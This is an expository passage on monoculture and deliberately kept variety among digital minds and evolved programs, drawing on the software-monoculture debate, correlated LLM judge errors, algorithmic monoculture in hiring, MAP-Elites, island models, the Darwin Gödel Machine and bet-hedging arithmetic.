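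Penalties that arrive this late protect variety only weakly. Suppose a common design leaves 2% more copies per round than its rival, and an attack hits only the common design every 100 rounds. Between attacks, the common design grows 7.2-fold relative to the rival, so an attack would have to destroy more than 86% of its copies to cancel the gain. If attacks came every ten rounds, destroying 18% would be enough.

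### The argument over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied the farming argument to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate had more than 97% of its market. They distinguished spare capacity from variety. A spare computer protects against random faults, because two machines seldom break down at once, but not against a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) if both machines have the flaw it exploits. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer's software was easy to predict.

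Suppose every design has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that destroys all its copies. A population with one design has a 10% chance of being wiped out in a given year. With four equally common designs and independent flaws, that chance falls to one in 10,000. The average loss is 10% a year in both cases, and an individual design gains nothing from being rare unless attackers concentrate on common ones.

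Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later had doubts about it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier 2010) points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also costs money and requires expertise, and one system that experts have secured may be safer than two that less skilled people run. Schneier added that having two systems is little better than having one, and contrasted this with the hundreds of kinds of potato that South American farmers grow.

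He also argued that a mixed network can be less secure, because an attacker needs a flaw in only one of its designs. In the example above, the chance that at least one of the four designs fails in a given year is 34%. Variety therefore helps if each failure stays contained but does harm if one compromised machine gives an attacker access to the rest.

Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monocultures "accurate but irrelevant". If an organisation used ten operating systems from unrelated vendors, one flaw would put only about a tenth of it at risk, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three. That objection might be weaker for digital minds if AI designers can easily produce new designs, though designers with similar ideas may produce similar flaws.

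The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the findings of a workshop on the plan. The participants thought that most attacks probably exploited configuration mistakes. One expertly built configuration would prevent many of these, but attackers would then turn to flaws in the software, which every machine would share. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture is a sensible defence if automatic changes make each copy slightly different.

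### Jobs that too few are doing

Unfilled tasks can also favour rare types. Suppose customers spend $80 a day on translation and $20 on proofreading. Each of 100 programs specialises in one job, and the programs doing each job split the money for it equally. If 95 programs translate, each earns 84 cents, while each of the five proofreaders earns $4. Owners would do better to copy proofreaders in place of translators until there were 20 proofreaders, when every program would earn $1.

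In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) argues that competition favours varied AI models. If several companies publish much the same article, they split the readers, so a model that does well alone may be worth little once rivals use it too. He tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers that no other player gives. He concludes that the uniformity generative AI produces is unlikely to last in competitive markets.

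The argument is convincing where customers pay for difference. It supports weaker conclusions about ancestry, because an owner could turn copies of one mind into both translators and proofreaders.

### Predictable players

A common type can also suffer because its members all make the same move. In the minority game, an odd number of players repeatedly choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) works out when a stronger AI model stops having an advantage over a weaker one.

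They assume that each weaker player picks the crowd's favourite side with probability 1/2 + ε, and that each stronger player picks the other side with probability q. The two groups balance when the stronger model's share of the players is

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8, f* is 25%. Among 100 players, the 75 weaker ones give the favourite side an average surplus of 15 votes, and the 25 stronger ones give the other side the same surplus. If more players use the stronger model and follow the same rule, the side they choose becomes the majority and they lose.

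In a pilot with 11 players, Chong and colleagues mixed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small and uncertain advantage over the weaker players. With two or three Pro players there was no advantage, and with six, the Pro players did worse than the weaker ones. The advantage disappeared when Pro players made up about 13% of the group, close to the predicted 14%, although the prediction's margin of error ran from 7% to 25%. Giving each player a private random number did not help, since few players used it. If owners copied players according to their winnings, the stronger model's share would presumably settle near f*, the share at which its advantage disappears, but no players were copied in this experiment.

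### Digital Red Queen

Rivalry can also push behaviour the other way. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the system searched for a new warrior that could beat the champions of earlier rounds, with the model writing and modifying the candidates. The researchers ran this process separately from 96 starting warriors, all written by people.

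They measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written opponents, and compared code by converting the text into lists of numbers. Over the rounds, champions beat or tied more of the human-written warriors. The scores of champions from separate runs also became more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Separate lineages were evolving similar behaviour through different code, much as insects and mammals both evolved eyes.

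The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers detected it only by pooling many runs. Their fitted curve suggests that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The measure also counts two warriors as alike if they beat the same opponents, even if they use different tactics, and warriors that win more often will tend to have similar scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the warriors' results converged than that their tactics did.

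Competition favoured variety when some champions formed cycles like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a mixed population, such a cycle can preserve all three types, because whenever one becomes common, the type that beats it does well. But cycles were 77% rarer when each new warrior had to fight as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. An owner of digital minds can store old opponents and test new designs against all of them, while organisms can't practise against extinct rivals. This source of variety may therefore be weaker among digital minds.

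A varied group still had strengths that its individual members lacked. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. On average, a specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 warriors, but 96.3% of the warriors lost to or tied with at least one specialist.

### Why more clones barely help

Asking several judges and averaging their answers reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance V, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

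[nV + n(n − 1)rV] / n² = V[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but r remains. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance is left.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.21 | r = 0.56 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% | 60% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 22% | 56% | 100% |

Copies that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1, so asking a hundred is no better than asking one. Copies that answer partly at random can differ, but averaging their answers doesn't remove the mistakes they all inherited from the original.

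The middle columns use error correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking language models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built on five small models had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a million judges would provide less information than 1.8 independent ones.

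Models with different owners can still make correlated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three models from Google.

A panel benefits when its judges make independent mistakes, but weak judges can still outvote strong ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of comparisons, this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. On another set, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 68.0%.

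*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same problem with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

Because identical copies make the same errors, a rare mind can have an advantage even if it is less accurate. Suppose a customer has an answer from one mind and adds an answer from another whose errors are independent and have 50% higher variance. Averaging the two answers reduces the error variance to 62.5% of the original, while adding an answer from an identical copy doesn't reduce it at all. A customer who wants only one answer would still choose the more accurate mind, so this advantage depends on how many customers pay for a second opinion.

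### Better for each firm, worse for both

Customers may also choose uniformity when variety would serve them better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

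If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would often get somebody else's first choice, which may be better. Yet both firms can still have reason to use the algorithm, as in this invented example of the average value of each firm's hire:

| Choices | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use human evaluators | 100 | 100 |
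| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 106 | 96 |
| Both use the algorithm | 98 | 98 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gains by choosing the algorithm, but both end up with 98 when they could have had 100.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can each choose the same hiring algorithm even though both would do better if they both used human evaluators. Their proof considers an algorithm that gradually becomes more accurate. When it is only as accurate as a human evaluator, a firm whose rival uses it prefers an independent opinion. As the algorithm improves, that firm eventually does equally well with either. At this point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as a firm using a human evaluator against a rival that uses the algorithm. That is worse than if both used human evaluators, because a more accurate rival is more likely to take the best candidates. A tiny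 further improvement makes the algorithm the strictly better choice for each firm, but still leaves both worse off than if they had both used human evaluators.

The proof requires that firms benefit from independent rankings and from less accurate rivals. Many models of ranking meet these conditions, but in one standard model sharing an algorithm does no harm. The losses can also be small. In one of their examples, the combined value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that under mild conditions, firms choosing for themselves get at least half of the best possible total. (The Kleinberg of the 2026 paper is Robert, and the Kleinberg of the 2021 paper is Jon.)

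When the algorithm is only slightly better than a human, Kleinberg and Raghavan find a stable outcome in which one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, because each gains by differing from the other. With a larger advantage, both firms adopt the algorithm and are worse off, because the improvement doesn't make up for the lost independence. If the advantage is large enough, both benefit. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a monoculture can be improved, for instance by combining several models in the shared algorithm.

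### Stronger selection among fewer cultures

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson applies selection to the shared norms of digital minds. He argues that some features of a culture, such as its values and marks of status, are hard to vary within a group and improve mainly when whole cultures compete. He thinks human cultures now change faster, face weaker selection and differ less from one another than they used to, so harmful changes can accumulate. His main example is falling fertility.

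Digital minds would probably face much stronger selection. If regulation lets copying push wages down to subsistence, a culture with harmful norms could succumb to poverty or war. But cheaper communication, closer trade and a finer division of labour would integrate their cultures and push them towards a world monoculture. Hanson sees one force towards variety, since different groups might handle the transition from humans to digital minds differently.

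These two trends partly cancel because selection among cultures requires cultures to differ. Strong selection would correct bad norms only if it acted before integration removed the alternatives. The variety Hanson expects from the transition might also be temporary.

### What clones gain from being alike

Defenders of a monoculture can reply that clones are easier to repair. Seed companies needed a new crop of seed to replace the Texas cytoplasm, while a software owner can write one fix and send it to every copy within hours. Schneier gives fast patching as one reason worms don't infect everyone. But an attack that doubles every ten minutes would reach a million copies in under three and a half hours, so a fix that took a day would come too late.

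Fast repair also weakens the selection that protects rare designs, because it makes a monoculture safer. In the two-type example, A's stable share is 75% when the penalty for being universal is 0.4. If faster repair halves the penalty to 0.2, A's stable share rises to 100% and B dies out.

Clones may also find it easier to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a language model tend to choose the same action, which helps when they need to match and hurts when they need to take different roles. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were better than people at coordinating on the same answer and worse at giving different ones. The models got better at giving different answers when instructed to list many valid ones and pick one at random. A team of clones could also divide up its work in advance, which would solve much of the problem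 of taking different roles without a second design.

Clones also have reason to trust each other, as in Shulman's superorganisms. This spares them the work of guarding against each other, but an attacker who found an argument or input that corrupted one copy could use it on the others.

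## Keeping variety on purpose

Rarity protects a design only if attackers, customers or rivals penalise common designs heavily enough. Otherwise, a population of exact copiers stays varied only if somebody deliberately maintains the variety. Engineers who breed programs have worked on this problem for decades, because their searches stall when the programs become too similar too early.

### Sharing the reward

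One of the oldest methods is fitness sharing, which the computer scientists David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in 1987. It lowers a program's score according to how many similar programs the population contains. Program i's shared score is

fᵢ / Σ sh(dᵢⱼ)

where fᵢ is its own score, dᵢⱼ is how much it differs from program j, and the sum runs over the whole population, including i itself. The function sh is 1 for identical programs and falls to 0 for programs that differ by more than a chosen amount. A program with no near relatives keeps its full score, while each of fifty identical copies gets a fiftieth of it.

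Suppose a cluster runs 100 programs. Some write code and score 9, and the rest check code and score 6. The operator divides each program's score by the number of programs of its type to get a shared score. With 50 of each type, a writer's shared score is 0.18 and a checker's is 0.12, so writers spread. At 60 writers and 40 checkers, every program gets 0.15 and the mix is stable, with an effective number of types of 1.9. Sharing scores introduces negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. Sakana's limit on the points each test question can supply works the same way.

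The operator has to decide which differences count, and this is easy to get wrong. If the cut-off for treating two programs as the same is too strict, a hundred trivial variations on the best program all keep their full scores. A designer who wanted more copies could produce such variations on purpose.

### A champion for every kind of behaviour

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It is a quality-diversity search method, which means it looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one.

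The operator first chooses some features and divides each into ranges. For programs that answer customers' questions, the features might be answer length, divided into five ranges, and memory use, divided into four, which makes a grid of 20 cells. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a program from the grid, changes a copy of it, tests the new program and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is empty, the algorithm puts the new program there. If not, the new program replaces the existing one only if it scores higher.

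A newcomer that scores 60 can therefore enter an empty cell even if ten programs elsewhere score above 80. The best program holds only one cell, however high it scores. Under truncation selection, its copies would have filled all 20 places within a few rounds.

The grid protects only the differences that the operator measures. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that high-performing solutions tend to have a lot in common, so the champions probably occupy a small part of the space of possible designs even when their behaviour varies widely. Twenty cells could contain small variations on one design, all with the same security flaw.

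### Islands and AlphaEvolve

Engineers can also split a population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. Each island may become uniform, but different islands can settle on different designs.

Islands slow a takeover without necessarily preventing it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that by default keeps up to 25 programs on five islands and sends each island's best program to neighbouring islands every 25 rounds. If the islands form a ring and one program beats all the others everywhere, it reaches every island after two exchanges, or 50 rounds. A ring of 101 islands would take 50 exchanges, or 1,250 rounds. If every island could send programs to every other, one exchange would be enough with either number of islands.

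Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models write and improve programs, combines islands with a grid. Researchers have applied it to 67 mathematical problems, and according to *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), it often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it. DeepMind disclosed little about how the program database works, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains how OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, implements one. In OpenEvolve, a new program joins its parent's island and then competes for one cell of that island's grid. A separate archive keeps the top performers from all the islands.

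*RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar database to invent search-engine formulas, again to avoid premature convergence. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested the parts separately and needed MAP-Elites to beat AlphaEvolve's results. It also compared islands connected in a ring, fully connected, and isolated. Some exchange between islands was crucial for the best results, but too much reduced variety and made results worse.

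In these systems, fixed rules determine which programs move between islands, but *AgenticEvolve* (2026) leaves part of the decision to AI agents. Each island's agent sees a list of strong programs from its two neighbours and chooses whether to use any of them. The archive also records every attempt, including failures. No arrangement is likely to suit every problem (*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, 2026).

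### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical AI that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent modifies its own code but leaves the language model unchanged. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code.

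Any agent in the archive that has not reached a perfect score can become the next parent. Its chance of being chosen is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. As in fitness sharing, success that has already produced many descendants counts for less.

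Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on two sets of programming tasks and compared it with three simpler versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0 | 28.0 |
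| No archive, keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all the progress, but this comparison exaggerates the value of variety. Without an archive, each working agent replaced its parent even if it was worse, so removing the archive removed selection as well as variety. The version that always modified the best agent is a fairer test. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on one set of tasks and about 8 points lower on the other. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

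The family tree shows that the advantage came from keeping agents that scored lower than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, and an operator who copied only the top performers would have deleted both. But a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive.

Later systems have kept the archive. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure for making improvements. They tested the system on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training robots. Over five runs, the median test score on the first task was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. On the second task, it was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. The zero is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent also scored zero, for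 giving its answers in the wrong format, and at least half of the runs without an archive never improved on that score.

An archive can also be a source of information. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task can study the record of how an agent from another lineage tackled it, and then edit its own code. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the best agent solved 93.2% with this method and 74.6% without it. Liu and colleagues could not afford many repeated runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The benefit depends on lineages behaving differently, since an agent would learn little from the record of a near-identical relative.

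### When less contact helps a group

Research on how groups of people solve problems has found an effect similar to that of islands. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members copied their more successful neighbours. Groups whose networks spread information better did worse in the long run, because everyone soon copied the same solution and stopped exploring.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea on people. Players in groups of six combined ingredients to make a virtual medicine. Each player had 72 attempts. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two paths, A and B, and the best medicines required the third ingredient from each path. In some groups, all six players could see each other's mixtures. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players occasionally moved between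 pairs from the 36th attempt on.

The fully connected groups did better at first. They copied quickly, usually committed to one path, and produced their best medicine after only 35 attempts on average. But none unlocked the third ingredient on both paths. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined them. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs had happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine.

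Other experiments have had the opposite result. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for its most valuable spot, and the groups whose members were linked by shorter chains of contact earned more. Derex and Boyd think the tasks explain the difference. On the map, a player could jump from any spot to any other, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still find a better one. In the medicine task, each discovery depended on earlier ones, so players who had gone far down one path had little reason to start on the other.

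Whether close contact helps a group also depends on how its members learn from each other. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that close contact helps when members copy the most common solution and hurts when they copy the most successful member. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying a neighbour's solution from asking the neighbour how to improve one's own. In their simulations of difficult problems, fully connected groups that only copied found worse solutions than the same members working alone. When members asked for advice instead, the fully connected network did best. Copying still helped by spreading good solutions to weaker members, and groups could get the benefits of both methods by collaborating first and copying later.

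These results support the case for keeping digital minds apart when the operator clones the best performer, which is pure copying. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports realistic evidence from 16 data science competitions in which participants adopted only better solutions. The groups with less efficient networks consistently did better. Exchanging advice, as agents do in the Mendel Gödel Machine, is less likely than cloning to make a population uniform. Complete isolation is seldom best, however. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* and *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) both report evidence for an intermediate amount of contact, the first mainly for people and the second for AI agents.

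Giving identical copies different starting points may matter more than choosing their network. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave a version of the map task to groups of 16 copies of one language model. Without instructions about where to begin, the copies tended to start at the centre of the map, and the choice of network made no significant difference. When the researchers added one sentence telling the copies to choose their first spot at random, networks with shorter chains of contact did better, as they had with people. Adding the sentence raised the groups' earnings by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

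Derex and Boyd mention that small, isolated human groups can lose skills when the few people who have them die. Digital minds mostly avoid this problem because each island can keep every skill in a file. An operator can therefore make islands as small and isolated as the search requires.

### Stored variety and running variety

Perfect copying also makes a large archive cheap to keep. Seeds in a seed bank slowly die, so curators have to grow new ones, but error correction can keep a file intact for as long as somebody maintains the storage. A thousand minds of a terabyte each would fit in a petabyte, and they use no processors until somebody runs them.

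A stored mind does nothing until someone runs it. If a cluster runs a million copies of one design and its owner stores one copy each of that design and 999 others, the effective number of types is 1,000 in the archive and 1 in the cluster. The stored minds cannot give a customer a second opinion, keep a service going when an attack disables the common design, or object to a bad decision. They also fall behind as the running minds keep learning and tools change.

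An archive makes recovery possible, as older kinds of seed did after the 1970 corn blight. Software could recover much faster than a crop, but the archive's owner would still have to notice the problem, know which stored design would solve it, and control the machines.

Some archives are used more actively, to help produce new designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine can use almost any stored agent as the parent of a new one, and OpenEvolve gives its language model a few stored programs as inspiration for writing a new one. Stored designs can therefore influence later ones without doing any of the current work, but only because someone programmed the system to consult them.

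### Wet years and dry years

The drawback of running several types is that some will be worse than others at any given moment. Whether competition permits this variety depends on how far into the future the competitors' performance is judged.

Suppose that type A triples in wet years and shrinks to a fifth in dry ones, while type B does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally common, and nobody can predict them. Growth multiplies from year to year, so one wet year and one dry year together leave A with 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its starting number. A therefore shrinks by about 23% a year, even though the average of its two growth factors is 1.6. The same is true of B.

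Suppose a lineage starts with 500 of each. After a wet year, it has 1,500 As and 100 Bs. Its owner overwrites 700 of the As with copies of B, so that there are 800 of each. The total has grown from 1,000 to 1,600, and it grows by 60% every year, wet or dry. After five wet years and five dry ones, a lineage that started with 1,000 As has 78 members left, whereas the mixed lineage has about 110,000.

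The yearly re-split is essential because without it, the 500 As and 500 Bs would each have shrunk by 23% a year, as they do separately. Exact copying makes the re-split easy, because the owner can make as many new Bs as they want from a few survivors or one stored file.

Biologists call such strategies bet-hedging. The standard example is a desert plant that keeps some seeds dormant even in a wet year, so that a later drought cannot kill them all. Dan Cohen analysed this mathematically in 1966. Hedging can speed growth even when one type is clearly better. If four years in five were wet, a lineage of As alone would grow by about 75% a year in the long run, but one that kept 84% As and 16% Bs would grow by about 94%.

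However, the mixed lineage is never the fastest grower in a single year, because A grows fastest in every wet year and B in every dry one. If an operator copies only each year's fastest grower, the mixed lineage disappears in the first year, and the cluster loses four fifths of its members the next time the weather changes. The mixed lineage does much better if the operator waits longer before choosing. The table shows the mixed lineage's chance of having grown the most.

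| Years before the operator chooses | Chance that the mixed lineage is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Harris's lineage exponent measures growth over an unlimited period, so the mixed lineage would rank first on it, at 1.6 compared with 0.77 for the others. An operator with a one-year horizon would not see this advantage.

The example also shows that stored variety is enough when changes are predictable, or rare and lasting, but that sudden, unpredictable changes require variety that is already running. If the owner could predict the weather, it could store both types, run only the right one and triple every year. It would do nearly as well if the weather came in long spells. Suppose ten wet years always follow ten dry ones, and the owner switches types after the first bad year of each spell. Its lineage then grows about 3,900-fold per spell,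 compared with 110-fold for the mixed lineage. But if each year is independent of the last, switching after a bad year doesn't help, and only a lineage already running both types will grow.

### Selection against experimenting

Variety is worth keeping because conditions change and because it helps in finding better designs. Natural selection can fail to preserve the ability to find those designs, as Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) showed in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*.

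The researchers used Avida, a virtual world of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They first fixed the mutation rate at 15 levels and let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation became the fittest. The researchers then let the mutation rate itself evolve. It settled far below the best fixed rate, whether it started above or below that rate. The final populations were orders of magnitude less fit than those that evolved at the best fixed rate.

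Clune and colleagues showed why by pitting programs with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so mutating hurt the programs immediately, before it had produced the improvements that would have outweighed the harm.

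How close mutation rates came to the optimum depended on the shape of the fitness landscape. Near-optimal rates evolved in simplified landscapes where improvement required getting worse only briefly or not at all, but rates evolved to be far too low when a wide valley separated a good design from a better one. In one version, a lineage with a quarter of the optimal mutation rate took over from the lineage with the optimal rate in 24 of 250 contests. It never did so when the researchers placed one member of the optimal-rate lineage on the far side of the valley, so that this lineage didn't have to wait for the right mutations.

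Other work suggests that selection can favour larger or more frequent mutations if conditions change enough. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulated proteins that evolved to make larger changes when their environment shifted faster or further. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains why poorly adapted populations could benefit from more mutation. But Clune and colleagues also tried changing environments, and mutation rates still evolved to be too low.

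A company that copies its best AI exactly is in the same position as the programs that never mutated. Suppose a rival starts out equal but uses a tenth of its hardware for experiments that have not yet succeeded, so it makes 10% fewer copies per round. After 50 rounds the rival has about 0.5% of the market, and an improvement that arrives in round 60 may be too late.

Digital minds can experiment using fewer resources than Avida's programs could. An owner can test a new design on a few machines and delete it if it fails, without letting it replace any working copies. A designer who can foresee a better design on the far side of a fitness valley can also skip the bad designs in between. Experimenting still takes resources, however. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 rounds of expensive tests to find agents that its successful lineage could use.

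### Who could pay

Somebody has to give up present output for later safety or discoveries. The most direct candidate is a lineage that judges itself by its long-run growth. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine, already chooses parents in roughly this way. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 7 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 30, while another solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 21 of 30. The totals are 15 and 25 out of 40, so the system will usually modify the second agent next, even though the first is better at the tasks.

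A mixed lineage has to survive long enough to benefit from its variety. There is a 1 in 32 chance of five wet years in a row, and over those years a lineage of As would multiply its size relative to the mixed lineage by 23. If it used its size to buy up the hardware, the next drought would come too late to help the mixed lineage. The mixed lineage could also break down from within, because 700 successful As have to give up their places to Bs after every wet year, and minds that cared about their own survival might refuse. The members of Shulman's superorganisms would accept this, but they are alike in values and often in ancestry, so a lineage whose members readily give up their places may have less variety to protect.

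A market could do the re-splitting instead. An investor could split her money equally between a company that runs only As and one that runs only Bs, and rebalance every year. She would get the same 60% growth as the mixed lineage, and neither company would need any foresight, but she would have to move money from each year's winner to the loser. Investors who instead put everything into last year's winner would lose about 23% a year and leave whichever type was about to be needed without funding.

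Markets also undersupply variety when the benefits go to other people. A company with a rare design may limit how far an attack can spread, but it can't charge its neighbours for this protection. If it spends a tenth of its hardware on alternatives, it has to charge about 11% more than a rival that doesn't. Customers will more readily pay for a second opinion they can use today than for a design that might lead to something good later.

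A government, or another authority that all the competitors obey, could make everyone share the burden of keeping variety. It could fund a public archive, pay for rare designs to keep running, or limit how common any design may become. A limit guarantees a minimum effective number of types. If no design may exceed a share c, the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed c, so the effective number is at least 1/c. With a limit of 25%, it is at least 4.

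That guarantee depends on how a design is defined. If four companies each held a quarter of the market with products built on the same base model, one flaw could disable them all. An authority that picked which designs to protect would also replace many independent judgments with its own. If it had enough power to preserve rivals, it would also have enough to forbid them, like the dominant institution in Forethought's report.

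Its authority might also stop at a national border. If a limit slowed one country's growth by 5% a year relative to a neighbour that had none, the country would have about 36% as much hardware as the neighbour after 20 years. A failure in the neighbour's single design could reverse their positions, but voters and investors might abandon the limit before that happened.
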